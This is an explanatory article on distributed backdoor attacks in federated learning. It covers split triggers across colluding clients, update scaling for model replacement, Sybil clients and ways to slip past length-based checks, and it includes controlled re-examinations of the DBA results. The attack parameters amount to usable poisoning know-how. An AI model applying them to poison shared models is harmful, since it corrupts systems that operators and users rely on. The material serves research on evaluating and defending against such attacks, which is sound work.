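# Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning: Triggers Split Across Colluding Clients

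## What is federated learning, and how can its participants plant a backdoor?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. What people type and photograph is useful for training, but it is private and there is a lot of it, so each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model. They called the phones clients and the coordinating computer the server. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, name Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's QuickType as products that use the method. They distinguish this cross-device setting, where clients may number in the millions or billions, from a cross-silo setting,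 where typically 2 to 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks want a joint model but cannot share their records.

The server never receives the clients' training data. This protects their privacy, but it also means the server cannot directly check what a client trained on or whether it trained honestly.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, typically 500 to 10,000 of them for a model trained on phones. At the start of round t the server picks a sample of the available clients and sends them the current shared model, G(t). Each selected client trains that model briefly on its own data and ends up with a slightly different model, L. It then sends back the difference, L − G(t), which is its update. The server averages the n updates it receives and adds the result to the shared model:

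G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) × [sum of the n updates]

The number η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the shared model moves towards the average. With η = 1 the new model is exactly the average of the clients' models, and with η = 0.1 it goes a tenth of the way there. Federated averaging, the original version of this procedure, gives more weight to clients with more data. The formula above gives every client the same weight, as much of the research on attacks does. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain this choice in *BackFed*, a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks, by noting that under the original rule a malicious client could gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

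The usual test setting has 100 clients, of which the server samples 10 in each round. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the distributed backdoor attack, used this setting for its image experiments, as did *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a controlled re-examination of the same attack. A real phone deployment is much larger. It selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices out of a million or more, and a given phone will probably take part only once, whereas each simulated client takes part in about one round in ten. That rate is between those of a phone network and a consortium of organisations, where most members join every round, so success rates from the simulation do not carry over directly to either.

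### Uneven data

People's phones hold different photographs, and hospitals see different mixes of patients. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) and imitate it by dividing a public dataset unevenly among simulated participants. They often use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes such as cars and birds.

Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, gave each of 100 clients 500 of these images. For each client they drew ten proportions, one for each class, from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. A single parameter, α, controls how uneven the mix is. When α is very large, all clients hold the same mix, and as α approaches zero, each client holds images of only one class. Uneven data hurts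 training, and in their most skewed settings plain averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy.

The method is still common. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats α = 0.5 as severely uneven. Xie and colleagues used 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Lian and colleagues also used 0.5. Other backdoor papers use values from 0.2 to 0.9, which is one of several reasons Dao and colleagues consider published results hard to compare.

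Uneven data across participants helps an attacker because honest updates already differ considerably from one another. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) ran 100 more training rounds on a CIFAR-10 model that was already 91% accurate. During those rounds, 28 of the 100 participants submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. A server that rejected every unusual model would therefore discard many honest ones.

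### What a backdoor is, and how researchers measure one

A backdoor is a hidden rule inside a trained model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular feature, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. Avent and colleagues contrast this with an untargeted attack, which makes the model worse, so the operator is likely to notice it.

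The trigger can be something that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 model label green cars as birds without changing the pictures. Research on distributed backdoors mostly uses a pixel pattern instead, such as a few white marks at a fixed place in the image, which the attacker must add to any picture they want the model to misclassify.

To plant such a backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some of its own training images, changes their labels to the target label and mixes them with correctly labeled clean images. Xie and colleagues put 5 triggered images into each batch of 64 on CIFAR-10, with "bird" as the target, and 20 into each batch on MNIST, with the digit 2. When they poisoned the full batch on MNIST, leaving no clean images, the shared model ended up classifying every image as a 2.

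That broken model had a 100% attack success rate, the main measure of a backdoor, which is why the measure never appears alone. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label, counting only inputs that do not already belong to the target class. Without that exclusion, an accurate CIFAR-10 model with no backdoor would score about 10% when the target is bird, since a tenth of the test images are birds. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The broken MNIST model had a clean accuracy of about 10%, too low for anyone to deploy it. A useful backdoor needs a high attack success rate and a clean accuracy close to that of an unattacked model.

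Once the attacker stops, honest clients go on training and their updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. Persistence is the attack success rate after a stated number of rounds in which only honest clients train. Lian and colleagues insist that a high success rate while the poisoning continues measures exposure, not persistence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted early in training soon disappeared, because honest updates are still large at that stage and share common patterns. Late in training, honest updates mostly reflect the quirks of individual datasets, so they tend to cancel out and leave the backdoor in place.

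Lian and colleagues also measure an attack's poisoning budget, which covers the number of malicious updates that reach the average, the number of poisoned samples used to produce them, the weight the updates carry in the average, and the number of trigger pixels in the samples. Without this measure, it is hard to tell whether an attack works because of its design or because it uses more poisoning.

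### Why one poisoned update fades, and how an attacker can amplify it

Suppose one of the ten selected clients is malicious. It trains a model X that responds to the trigger and sends back the difference X − G(t), as the other clients do with their own models. After averaging, one tenth of that change reaches the shared model if η = 1, and one hundredth if η = 0.1. The other nine updates don't contain the backdoor, and the updates in the next rounds probably won't either.

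The arithmetic matches experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in which the model did not learn the backdoor when a single attacker poisoned its data in one round and otherwise followed the training protocol. An attacker can make up for dilution by poisoning over many rounds so that the small contributions accumulate, but only if the server often selects the attacker's clients.

Alternatively, the attacker can multiply. Nothing in the basic procedure forces a client to send the update that its training produced, so it can send that update times some factor γ. Take η = 0.1, n = 10 and γ = 100. The malicious change enters the shared model with weight (0.1/10) × 100 = 1, that is, at full strength:

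G(t+1) = G(t) + 1 × (X − G(t)) + 0.01 × [sum of the nine honest updates]

The two G(t) terms cancel, leaving X plus a hundredth of the honest updates. If the model has nearly finished training, those updates are small, so the new shared model is practically the attacker's own. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. In general the factor has to be n/η. Xie and colleagues print the ratio upside down, but the factor of 100 in their image experiments fits n/η. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use n for all 100 participants rather than the ten selected and set η = 1, so each update still has a weight of 0.01 and the factor is again 100. An attacker who knows neither n nor η can raise the factor from round to round and watch how well the backdoor works.

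On CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants and scaled their updates did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned their data.

Scaling up an update makes it easier to detect. An update multiplied by 100 is a hundred times longer than the one that training produced, where length means the overall size of the change across all the model's parameters. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) measured honest updates on a handwriting task and found that in most rounds nine out of ten had a length below 2. A server that checks only length may therefore be able to spot a scaled update, though real server filters also use other signals.

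Scaling can also damage the model. When Xie and colleagues used a factor of 110 on Tiny-ImageNet, an image set with 200 classes, clean accuracy fell to 2.75% in the round of the attack. Accuracy usually recovers after some rounds of honest training, but an operator who tests the model right after the attack will notice the drop. A smaller factor can be enough. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate was already above 90% at a factor of 40 and hardly rose after that, although larger factors made the backdoor last longer.

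Several attackers in the same round can split the scaling between them. Five clients that each multiply their update by 20 have the same combined effect as one client that multiplies its update by 100, since 5 × 0.01 × 20 = 1, and each of the five updates is much less conspicuous. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this on a word-prediction task. The attacker controlled 5 of 100 participants and sent malicious updates of ordinary length, and the shared model still produced the attacker's word about half the time.

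### Who the attackers are and what they control

The usual threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do, gives the attacker full control over its own clients. It chooses their training data, training method and settings, can alter their trained models before sending them to the server, and can change its approach from round to round. It cannot change the averaging rule or the data or training of honest clients. The server sends the current model to every selected client, so the attacker gets a copy whenever one of its clients is selected.

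In this setting, the server is honest. Dao and colleagues assume that it can inspect each update but has no clean data of its own for testing the model. Some deployments use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects privacy by revealing only the combined update, so the server cannot inspect individual clients' updates.

Papers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. In *BackFed*, the attacker does not know which averaging rule the server uses, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the attacker knows the server's detector and trains the malicious model to evade it. Attackers who know less are easier to stop, so a defence tested only against them may fail against better-informed ones.

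A backdoor's success depends heavily on how many clients the attacker controls. Sun and colleagues used 3,383 writers as clients, with 30 in each round, and found that backdoors worked much less well when the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of clients. Dao and colleagues assume 10%. That is ten clients in a laboratory simulation of 100, but 100,000 in a network of a million phones, and it is unclear how an attacker would gain control of that many.

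The malicious clients may be compromised devices, such as phones infected with malware. These phones have real owners and real data, but the server rarely selects the same one twice, so the attacker needs many of them. In the cross-silo setting, the malicious clients may be colluding organisations. There would be few of them, but they can take part in nearly every round, and Avent and colleagues point out that even one malicious member could have an enormous effect.

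The easiest method may be to use Sybil identities, where one attacker registers many fake clients. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) explains that because all clients have equal influence, an attacker with enough fake ones can overpower the honest majority. Two Sybils were enough to make a digit classifier read 1 as 7, according to the survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024). Equal weights stop a client from gaining influence by inflating its dataset, but an attacker can still gain influence by adding clients. Fake clients have no users and so no data of their own. Existing attacks often share data between clients instead, which *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) calls costly. Operators can also verify identities or limit how many new clients may join per round, as *On the Security and Privacy of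 Federated Learning* (2025) notes.

The term controlled clients covers all of the attacker's clients, since averaging works the same way wherever they come from. The attack's effect also depends on how often they take part. Under random participation, the server samples them like any other clients, so four controlled clients among 100 contribute an average of 0.4 malicious updates per round. Under forced participation, the experimenter includes them in every round, which makes measurements cleaner but lets them take part far more often than random sampling usually would.

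Controlled clients can also collude by agreeing on a target label and coordinating what each one trains on and sends. Xie and colleagues split the trigger among colluding clients, so that each trains on only one piece of the pattern, paired with the shared target label. The averaged model then responds to the full pattern, although no client trained on all of it.

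## How does the split-trigger attack work, step by step?

Before poisoning anything, the attackers design the full trigger, choose the target label, split the trigger into one piece per attacker, and decide who holds which piece and who poisons in which round. After that they don't need to communicate. Lian and colleagues list DBA, the original split-trigger attack, as an attack that only requires offline coordination. Some later attacks require the controlled clients to exchange information in every round.

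### What each attacker trains for

Xie and colleagues write the two aims of an ordinary backdoor attacker, high attack success and high clean accuracy, as a sum that the attacker makes as large as possible by adjusting w, the parameters of its local model:

maximise over w: Σ [poisoned images] P(G(t+1) labels R(x, φ) as τ) + Σ [clean images] P(G(t+1) labels x as y)

Here G(t+1) is the next shared model, x an image, y its correct label, τ the target label and P a probability. The function R stamps a trigger, described by φ, on the image. The attacker splits its data into non-overlapping poisoned and clean sets, so each image counts in only one of the two sums.

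The split-trigger attack replaces φ with φ(i), which describes attacker i's own piece of the trigger. Four attackers solve separate optimization problems, none of which contains the full trigger. The attack's formula also includes the scaling factor γ and the number of rounds between poisonings, because the next shared model depends on both.

No attacker can compute this sum, because G(t+1) depends on updates that other clients have not sent yet. In the experiments, each attacker trains only its local model with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, and relies on averaging or scaling to carry the result into the shared model.

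The objective also has no term that rewards the pieces for working together. Each attacker only trains the model to predict the target label when that attacker's own piece is present. The formula doesn't determine whether the shared model will respond to the assembled pattern, which it has never seen, so Xie and colleagues had to test this by experiment.

### The shape of the trigger

DBA describes an image trigger by three numbers, which are the width of each piece in pixels, the gap between the left and right pieces and between the upper and lower ones, and the location, or the whole pattern's distance from the top left corner of the image.

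For MNIST, whose images are 28 by 28 pixels, the trigger size, gap and location are 4, 2 and 0. Each piece is a white bar four pixels wide and one pixel high. One attacker's bar fills columns 1 to 4 of the top row, and another's fills columns 7 to 10. The other two bars fill the same columns in row 4. The full trigger has 16 pixels, about 2% of the image, and each attacker uses 4 of them.

The other image triggers follow the same plan. On CIFAR-10, each bar is 6 pixels wide with a gap of 3 pixels, and the full trigger has 24 pixels. Tiny-ImageNet has larger images, so its bars are 10 pixels wide and two rows high, and the full trigger has 80 pixels. The target label for Tiny-ImageNet is "bullfrog".

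A malicious MNIST client trains on batches of 64 images. In each batch, it adds its bar of the trigger to 20 images, changes their labels to "2" and leaves the other 44 unchanged. It goes over its data ten times at half the learning rate of an honest client, which goes over its data once. The extra passes help the local model learn the backdoor, and the lower learning rate keeps that model fairly close to the shared one.

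Four attackers who each change 4 pixels on 20 images alter a total of 320 pixels per batch, the same number as a single attacker who changes all 16 pixels on 20 images. Xie and colleagues chose these numbers to compare the two attacks with the same number of trigger pixels.

### The same attack on loan records

A trigger need not be an image. Xie and colleagues also attacked a model that predicts a loan's status, such as "current", "late" or "fully paid", from 91 features of the borrower and the loan. They divided more than 1.8 million records from the lender LendingClub by US state into 51 clients, which is closer to the cross-silo setting.

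Three attackers split a trigger of six features, two each. To poison a record, an attacker sets its two features to values slightly above the highest in the data, so that no honest record has the same values. It then changes the label to "Does not meet the credit policy. Status: Fully Paid", a rare class with fewer than 2,000 examples. The attacker poisons ten records in each batch of 64.

The six features include counts of seriously overdue accounts and public-record bankruptcies. Xie and colleagues chose these features because they had little weight in the clean model, and their later tests support this choice.

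### Two schedules

The attackers follow one of two poisoning schedules, both of which Xie and colleagues adopted from Bagdasaryan and colleagues. In the first, all attackers take part in every round and send the updates their training produced, without scaling them. Randomly chosen honest clients bring the total number of participants to ten.

Xie and colleagues included the attackers in every round to see the difference between the attacks quickly and to remove the effect of random client selection. If a server picked 10 of 100 clients at random, it would pick four particular clients together only about once in 18,700 rounds.

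The attackers also let the shared model train on clean data first. When they poisoned from the beginning, clean accuracy stayed low and training converged poorly. The repeated attack therefore starts once the model is accurate, at round 10 on MNIST, round 20 on Tiny-ImageNet and round 200 on CIFAR-10. The public code from Xie, Huang and colleagues includes pretrained clean models, so anyone repeating the experiments can skip those early rounds.

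The second schedule uses one scaled injection per attacker. On MNIST the four attackers take turns:

1. In round 12 the first attacker receives the shared model, trains it on images with its own bar and multiplies the resulting update by 100, which makes the new shared model practically its own.
2. In round 13 only honest clients train, and they wear the new backdoor down a little.
3. In round 14 the second attacker receives a model that has already learned something about the first bar. It trains that model on its own bar and sends back another scaled update, which again replaces the shared model.
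4. The third and fourth attackers do the same in rounds 16 and 18, with an honest round in between.

The trigger pieces therefore reach the model one after another, and averaging hardly mixes them. Each attacker's update keeps the effects of earlier attackers' poisoning, except what honest training and its own training have erased. In the repeated schedule, by contrast, the server averages four differently poisoned updates in the same round.

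The baseline on this schedule is one attacker who trains on the full trigger and injects once, in round 18. Both attacks finish in the same round, so Xie and colleagues can compare how quickly each backdoor fades. They use the repeated schedule to test how easily a backdoor gets in and the scaled schedule to test how long it lasts.

### Results against the single-attacker baseline

Xie and colleagues scored both attacks by putting the full trigger on test inputs, whether the attackers had trained on the full trigger or on pieces of it. On the repeated schedule, the split-trigger attack had the higher success rate on all four datasets. Its success rate also rose faster, and on MNIST it levelled off higher. In the split-trigger attack, the full trigger succeeded more often than any single piece, although no attacker had trained on the full trigger.

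On the scaled schedule, both attacks reached a high success rate as soon as they were complete, but the single attacker's backdoor faded faster as honest clients kept training. After 50 more rounds on MNIST, the full trigger still worked on 89% of test images under the split attack and 21% under the single-attacker baseline. This is the most striking evidence that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor more persistent.

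On CIFAR-10, the single attacker's success rate dropped right after the injection and then slowly rose, instead of declining steadily. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had seen the same dip. They suggested that because the attacker takes small training steps, its model stays close to the old shared model, and most of the models immediately around it do not contain the backdoor. Honest clients take larger steps and soon move the shared model away from that spot. In their account, the injection has also pushed the model in the direction of the backdoor, so further training often leads back to a version that contains it.

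Xie and colleagues call the comparison fair because both attacks injected nearly the same number of trigger pixels. Exact equality was hard to arrange because the clients' data vary, but the split attack used 99.2% as many pixels as the baseline on the loan data, 96.4% on MNIST, 99.0% on CIFAR-10 and 99.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. If anything, having fewer pixels puts the split attack at a slight disadvantage.

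Most of the rest of the attack differed, however. The MNIST budgets look like this, counting one training batch from each attacker:

| | Split trigger | Single-attacker baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 4 | 1 |
| Poisoned images | 80 | 20 |
| Trigger pixels on each poisoned image | 4 | 16 |
| Trigger pixels in total | 320 | 320 |
| Malicious updates per round, repeated schedule | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
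| Scaled injections, scaled schedule | 4 | 1 |

Lian and colleagues base their criticism on this mismatch. Xie and colleagues matched the trigger pixels across the two attacks but not the number of attackers, and the extra attackers add poisoned images and weight in the average. On the repeated schedule, 40% of the updates in every round came from the split attack, against 10% from the baseline. On the scaled schedule, the split attack replaced the shared model four times and the baseline replaced it once. Any of these differences could make the backdoor stronger or longer-lasting, even if splitting the trigger had no effect.

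In a footnote to their 2020 paper, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that several clients can use the same full trigger, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already shown. That attack would have been the natural comparison for the split attack, but the main experiments compare four attackers with one. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues give the single attacker as many injections as the split attack, with mixed results, though they don't consider that test entirely fair.

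The experiments show that four attackers, each using one piece of the trigger, can plant a backdoor that the full trigger activates. They also show that this works better than one attacker using the whole trigger, but not why.

### What makes the attack stronger or weaker

Xie and colleagues then varied the attack's settings one at a time, nearly always on the scaled schedule. They recorded attack success and clean accuracy when the last piece of the trigger was inserted, and again 40 rounds later on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, 90 on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 30 on the loan data. Almost all of these tests measure only the split attack, so they are useful for tuning it but provide little evidence about whether it beats a whole-trigger attack.

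A larger scaling factor raised the success rate at the moment of injection and raised the later success rate even more, so the gap between the two narrowed. It also reduced clean accuracy in the round of the attack, especially for more complex networks. The loan model, which has only three fully connected layers, lost no accuracy. The networks for the three image datasets all did, and the much larger Tiny-ImageNet network lost the most. Xie and colleagues chose a factor of 100 for images. For the loan data they give 100 in the main comparison and 30 in the tests of individual settings, remarking that this dataset is easier to attack.

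The location test moved the whole MNIST trigger pattern diagonally from the top left corner towards the centre and on to the right edge, then down that edge to the bottom corner. Attack success was high near the corners and low in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve. On Tiny-ImageNet, the success rate 40 rounds later followed the same curve.

The middle of an image usually contains the object. On MNIST, an offset of 9 pixels centres the trigger horizontally and puts it slightly above the middle, where most digits have ink. The model needs those pixels to tell a 3 from an 8, so a white bar there interferes with useful evidence when the attacker trains. Afterwards, honest clients keep adjusting how the model reads the same pixels, which quickly removes the backdoor. A corner of an MNIST image is nearly always black, so honest training changes the weights that read it very little.

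Xie and colleagues report main accuracies for this test of 91.57% for the corner and 1.45% for the centre after 40 rounds, but these are probably attack success rates. The numbers fit the U-shaped curve for attack success much better. A classifier that guessed among ten digits would score about 10%, and it is hard to see how 40 rounds of honest training could leave one at 1.45%.

In the loan data, the closest equivalent to trigger location is how much the model relies on the trigger's features. When the trigger used six features that the clean model hardly relied on, the backdoor still worked on 85.72% of test records after 20 rounds. When it used six important features, including the outstanding principal and the size of the last payment, the backdoor worked on none. The explanation for the images also applies here, since honest clients retrain the model on outstanding principal in every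 round and hardly at all on tax liens.

They also tried wider gaps between the pieces. The attack did badly with one piece in each corner of the image, but Lian and colleagues did not find this on CIFAR-10.

Widening the bars that make up the trigger raised the attack's success rate, both immediately and later, until the gains levelled off. Xie and colleagues tested sizes up to 12 pixels on MNIST and 30 on Tiny-ImageNet and concluded that oversized triggers gain little. With bars one pixel wide on MNIST, each attacker had only one white pixel, and the attack did poorly. The single attacker, with all four pixels, did little better, and its success rate fell below 10% within four rounds.

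This limits how finely attackers can cut a trigger. Sixteen attackers could each take one pixel of the standard MNIST pattern, but the pieces would be too small to learn from. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), which develops a later attack from DBA, likewise notes that using one part gives the ordinary whole-trigger attack, while using too many makes the pieces tiny and weakens the backdoor. An attacker who wants to use more clients must therefore use a larger trigger or give several clients the same pixels.

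As the number of poisoned images per batch rose from 1 towards 64, the attack's success rose and then fell. Training on more poisoned images strengthens the backdoor but leaves fewer clean images to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Scaling makes this worse because a scaled update replaces the shared model with the attacker's, so the shared model loses whatever abilities the attacker's model has lost.

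With all 64 images poisoned, the CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet models effectively had to relearn their main task. Their clean accuracy returned to normal after 90 and 40 rounds, respectively, but the MNIST model did not recover. Neither outcome suits an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

The last setting, the **interval**, is the number of rounds from one attacker's injection to the next. An interval of 0 means all the attackers inject in the same round, and an interval of 1 means they inject in consecutive rounds. The standard MNIST schedule, with injections in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, has an interval of 2.

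When all the attackers injected at once, the attack failed on every dataset. The arithmetic of scaling explains it. A factor of 100 is just enough for one attacker's change to enter the shared model at full strength. Four such changes in one round give, if we ignore the small honest updates,

G(t+1) = G(t) + (X1 − G(t)) + (X2 − G(t)) + (X3 − G(t)) + (X4 − G(t)) = X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 − 3G(t)

where X1 to X4 are the attackers' local models. The result is no longer any one of those models, or their average. All four attackers trained towards the same target label from the same starting point, so their changes partly agree, and the shared model takes the common part of the step four times over. It lands far from anything that an attacker trained, and clean accuracy collapses.

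Attackers can avoid the problem by sharing the scaling between them, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did. Four attackers would then use a factor of 25 each, and the new shared model would be close to the average of X1 to X4. Xie and colleagues gave every attacker the same factor and kept it unchanged when they varied the interval. They therefore showed that four full-strength replacements in one round fail, but did not test four quarter-strength ones. Poisoning at the same time is not an obstacle in itself, since all the attackers do it in every round of the repeated schedule, where each MNIST update has a weight of only 0.1.

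Very long intervals can also weaken the attack, because honest training may erase the first pieces before the last one arrives. On MNIST and the loan data, the success rate peaked at an intermediate interval. Xie and colleagues suggest that attackers do best when they let the model settle before injecting the next piece.

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, by contrast, any interval from 1 to 50 rounds between injections gave much the same result, even though an interval of 50 puts the first and last injections 150 rounds apart. Xie and colleagues infer that a single piece of the trigger leaves a long-lasting trace that still contributes when the full trigger appears. That may be right, but the test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. They measured success just after the fourth attacker had replaced the shared model with one trained on the fourth piece, which is part of the full trigger. If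 that piece alone were enough to set off the backdoor, the early injections could fade completely and the results would still look much the same at every interval.

They also count being able to wait between injections as an advantage over the single attacker. In their baseline, the single attacker injects only once, but a client in federated learning can poison again the next time the server selects it.

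## Is a split trigger stronger than the full trigger in the same hands?

The 2020 comparison changed both the trigger and the number of attackers. Separating the two effects requires a third attack, in which the same four clients all train on the full trigger. If they do about as well as the four clients with pieces of the trigger, the extra attackers explain the result, but if they do worse, splitting the trigger itself strengthens the attack.

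Lian and colleagues made this comparison and found that most of the advantage comes from the extra attackers. Splitting the trigger had a smaller effect, and it could help or hurt depending on how long the attackers trained and where the pieces of the trigger were placed in the image.

### What an attack spends

Lian and colleagues describe an attack's budget with five numbers: how many clients the attacker controls, how many malicious updates they submit (U), how many poisoned samples they use to produce those updates (P), how much weight the updates carry in the average over the whole attack (Ω), and how many trigger pixels the poisoned samples contain in total (Q). Two attacks are update-matched if they have the same U, P and Ω, and pixel-matched if they have the same U and Q.

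A split-trigger attack and a whole-trigger attack cannot match on both samples and pixels, because

Q = P × (trigger pixels on each sample)

and splitting changes the last factor. Take the 16-pixel MNIST trigger and four attackers who each poison 20 images per batch. With the full trigger they use 80 × 16 = 1,280 trigger pixels, and with pieces 80 × 4 = 320. To get down to 320 pixels, the whole-trigger attackers would have to poison only 20 images between them, five each. An experimenter can equalise the poisoned images or the trigger pixels, but has to give up the other.

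Which match is fairer depends on what limits the attacker. Poisoned images stay on the attacker's devices, where the server can't count their trigger pixels, so the attacker can easily add more until clean accuracy suffers. Getting more clients into the average is much harder, which is a reason to prefer the update-matched comparison. The pixel-matched comparison is narrower and tests whether a fixed number of trigger pixels works better spread thinly over many images or concentrated on a few.

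The 2020 comparison fits neither definition, since only the trigger pixels were nearly equal.

### What earlier studies compared

Lian and colleagues searched three databases and followed citations to find studies in which several clients plant a backdoor together. None of the nineteen they found compares a split trigger with the full trigger used by the same attackers. Some later work changes the number of attackers again. The attack in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, for example, gives 14 different combinations of pieces to 14 clients, so a comparison with DBA's four clients can't separate the effect of the new design from the effect of ten extra attackers.

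The evidence on persistence is also thin. Twelve of the nineteen studies report no attack success rate from a period when only honest clients train, although researchers claim greater persistence as one of the main advantages of distributed backdoors.

The search has gaps. Eight relevant reports were not available in full, and language-model assistants did the first screening, though the researchers checked every study that was included. A missing study or two could change "none" to "hardly any", but would change little else.

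Lian and colleagues also examined fifteen papers from 2021 to 2025 that run DBA as a standard attack, mostly to test a defence. Four of them do not state how many clients ran the attack, and eight do not state whether the server sampled those clients or the experimenter placed them in each round. Three happen to include a whole-trigger attack with the same number of attackers, and only one includes it by design.

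*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack that poisons only the layers that matter most to the backdoor. Zhuang and colleagues compared it with two older attacks, DBA and an ordinary whole-trigger attack. In tests of each attack, one malicious client took part in every round.

With plain averaging and uneven data on CIFAR-10, the whole-trigger attack had an average success rate of 70.5% on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, while the split-trigger attack (DBA) had 10.9%. On the larger VGG-19 network, the rates were 74.7% and 25.9%. Both attacks reached 99.9% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. These figures come from a published table meant to demonstrate a different attack.

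This comparison puts DBA at a disadvantage in one respect, because with a single malicious client per round, two pieces of the trigger never enter the same average, whereas on DBA's repeated schedule all four always do. Dao and colleagues also found the split trigger weaker when both kinds of attacker controlled the same share of clients.

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) gives similar evidence, though it does not compare DBA with a whole-trigger attack. Fang and Chen consider it unrealistic to fix the number of attackers in each round, since a server cannot know which clients are malicious. When they let the server choose clients at random, far fewer attackers took part, and DBA failed on Tiny-ImageNet even with no defence on the server.

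### The same four clients, with and without the split

Lian and colleagues start from a shared model already trained on clean data. They run the attack for 200 rounds, with the usual 10 of 100 clients chosen at random in each round. The attacker-controlled clients then leave, and honest clients train for another 100 rounds. The trigger is DBA's own, four bars a few pixels apart in the top left corner. On CIFAR-10, each attacker poisons 5 of the 64 images in a batch, makes six passes over its data and sends its update unscaled.

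The experiment has three arms. In arm A, one client attacks with the full trigger. In arm B, four clients do so, and in arm C the same four clients attack with one piece each. All three arms use the same division of the data, the same controlled clients and the same sequence of sampled clients, so luck cannot explain why one arm does better than another. Each arm ran five times with different random seeds, which change all of these choices.

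The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are averages over the five seeds:

| | Arm A: one attacker, full trigger | Arm B: four attackers, full trigger | Arm C: four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected malicious updates | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Poisoned images, relative to arm B | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger pixels, relative to arm B | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Attack success at the end of the attack | 51.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
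| Attack success after 100 honest rounds | 17.2% | 53.2% | 43.6% |

Comparing only the first and last arms, as Xie and colleagues did, would put the split trigger ahead by 35 points at the end of the attack and by 26 points after 100 honest rounds. That whole lead comes from the extra attackers. As the middle column shows, adding three attackers with the full trigger gains about 36 points at both times. Splitting the trigger among the four then loses 0.6 points at the end of the attack and 9.6 points after the honest rounds.

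The 9.6-point difference is an average over five seeds with mixed results. After the honest rounds, the split trigger was 26.2 points behind in one seed and 4.3 points ahead in another. The gain from adding attackers appeared in all five.

In another run, four attackers used the full trigger but poisoned only a quarter as many images. They used about as many poisoned images and trigger pixels as the single attacker, but spread them over four times as many updates. Their success rate at the end of the attack was about 81%, only 6.4 points below that of the four attackers who poisoned the full number of images, while the single attacker reached 51.5%. The number of updates and their weight in the average, which the 2020 comparison left unequal, therefore mattered much more than the number of poisoned images.

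This run is also the pixel-matched baseline for the split trigger, and the comparison produces DBA's best result in the compact layout on CIFAR-10. At the end of the attack, the split trigger was 5.8 points ahead and led in every seed. After 100 honest rounds, it was 1.5 points behind, though it led in some seeds. Spreading the same pixels over more images seems to help implant the backdoor but not make it last longer.

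Lian and colleagues repeated the three arms with forced participation, which is closer to DBA's repeated schedule. All four attackers joined each of 20 rounds, so they submitted 80 updates, the average number under random sampling over 200 rounds. The single attacker reached 74.0%, the four with the full trigger 92.0% and the four with pieces of it 92.4%. After 100 honest rounds, these had fallen to 15.8%, 32.0% and 26.0%. The order is much the same as before, although all three backdoors faded faster after the short attack.

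In the main experiment, adding attackers raised the success rate in every seed, across three datasets, two networks per dataset, two kinds of participation and two measurement times. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 64.6 points, and went up to 83.4 points with 14 attackers instead of four. Splitting the trigger changed the success rate by anywhere from −16.5 to +18.5 points, excluding cases where the two attacks were not equally well tuned.

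### Small networks need longer training

The split trigger did much worse in those left-out cases. On MNIST, with a small convolutional network, four attackers with the full trigger reached 92.0%, while four with pieces of it reached 36.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 94.4% and 40.6%. These averages combine seeds where the model learned the pieces well with seeds where it hardly learned them.

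The cause was the number of passes that attackers made over their data. Lian and colleagues had tried two, four and six passes and chosen the smallest number that took the four whole-trigger attackers to 90% success, which was two for these datasets. Two passes are enough to learn a 16-pixel pattern but often too few for a bar of four pixels. With six passes, the split trigger was ahead by less than two points on both datasets at the end of the attack. After 100 honest rounds, it was ahead by 8.7 points on MNIST and 4.9 on Fashion-MNIST. The 8.7-point lead is uncertain, since single seeds ranged from 21.9 points behind to 21.3 ahead.

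Tuning an experiment for one side and then applying the same settings to the other can thus produce a gap of more than 50 points, a bias that Lian and colleagues point out. The same problem may affect the single attacker, whose settings they also did not tune separately. With more passes, it might have done better on the small networks, which would shrink the benefit of extra attackers there. This is less of a concern on CIFAR-10, where every attacker already made six passes, the most tested.

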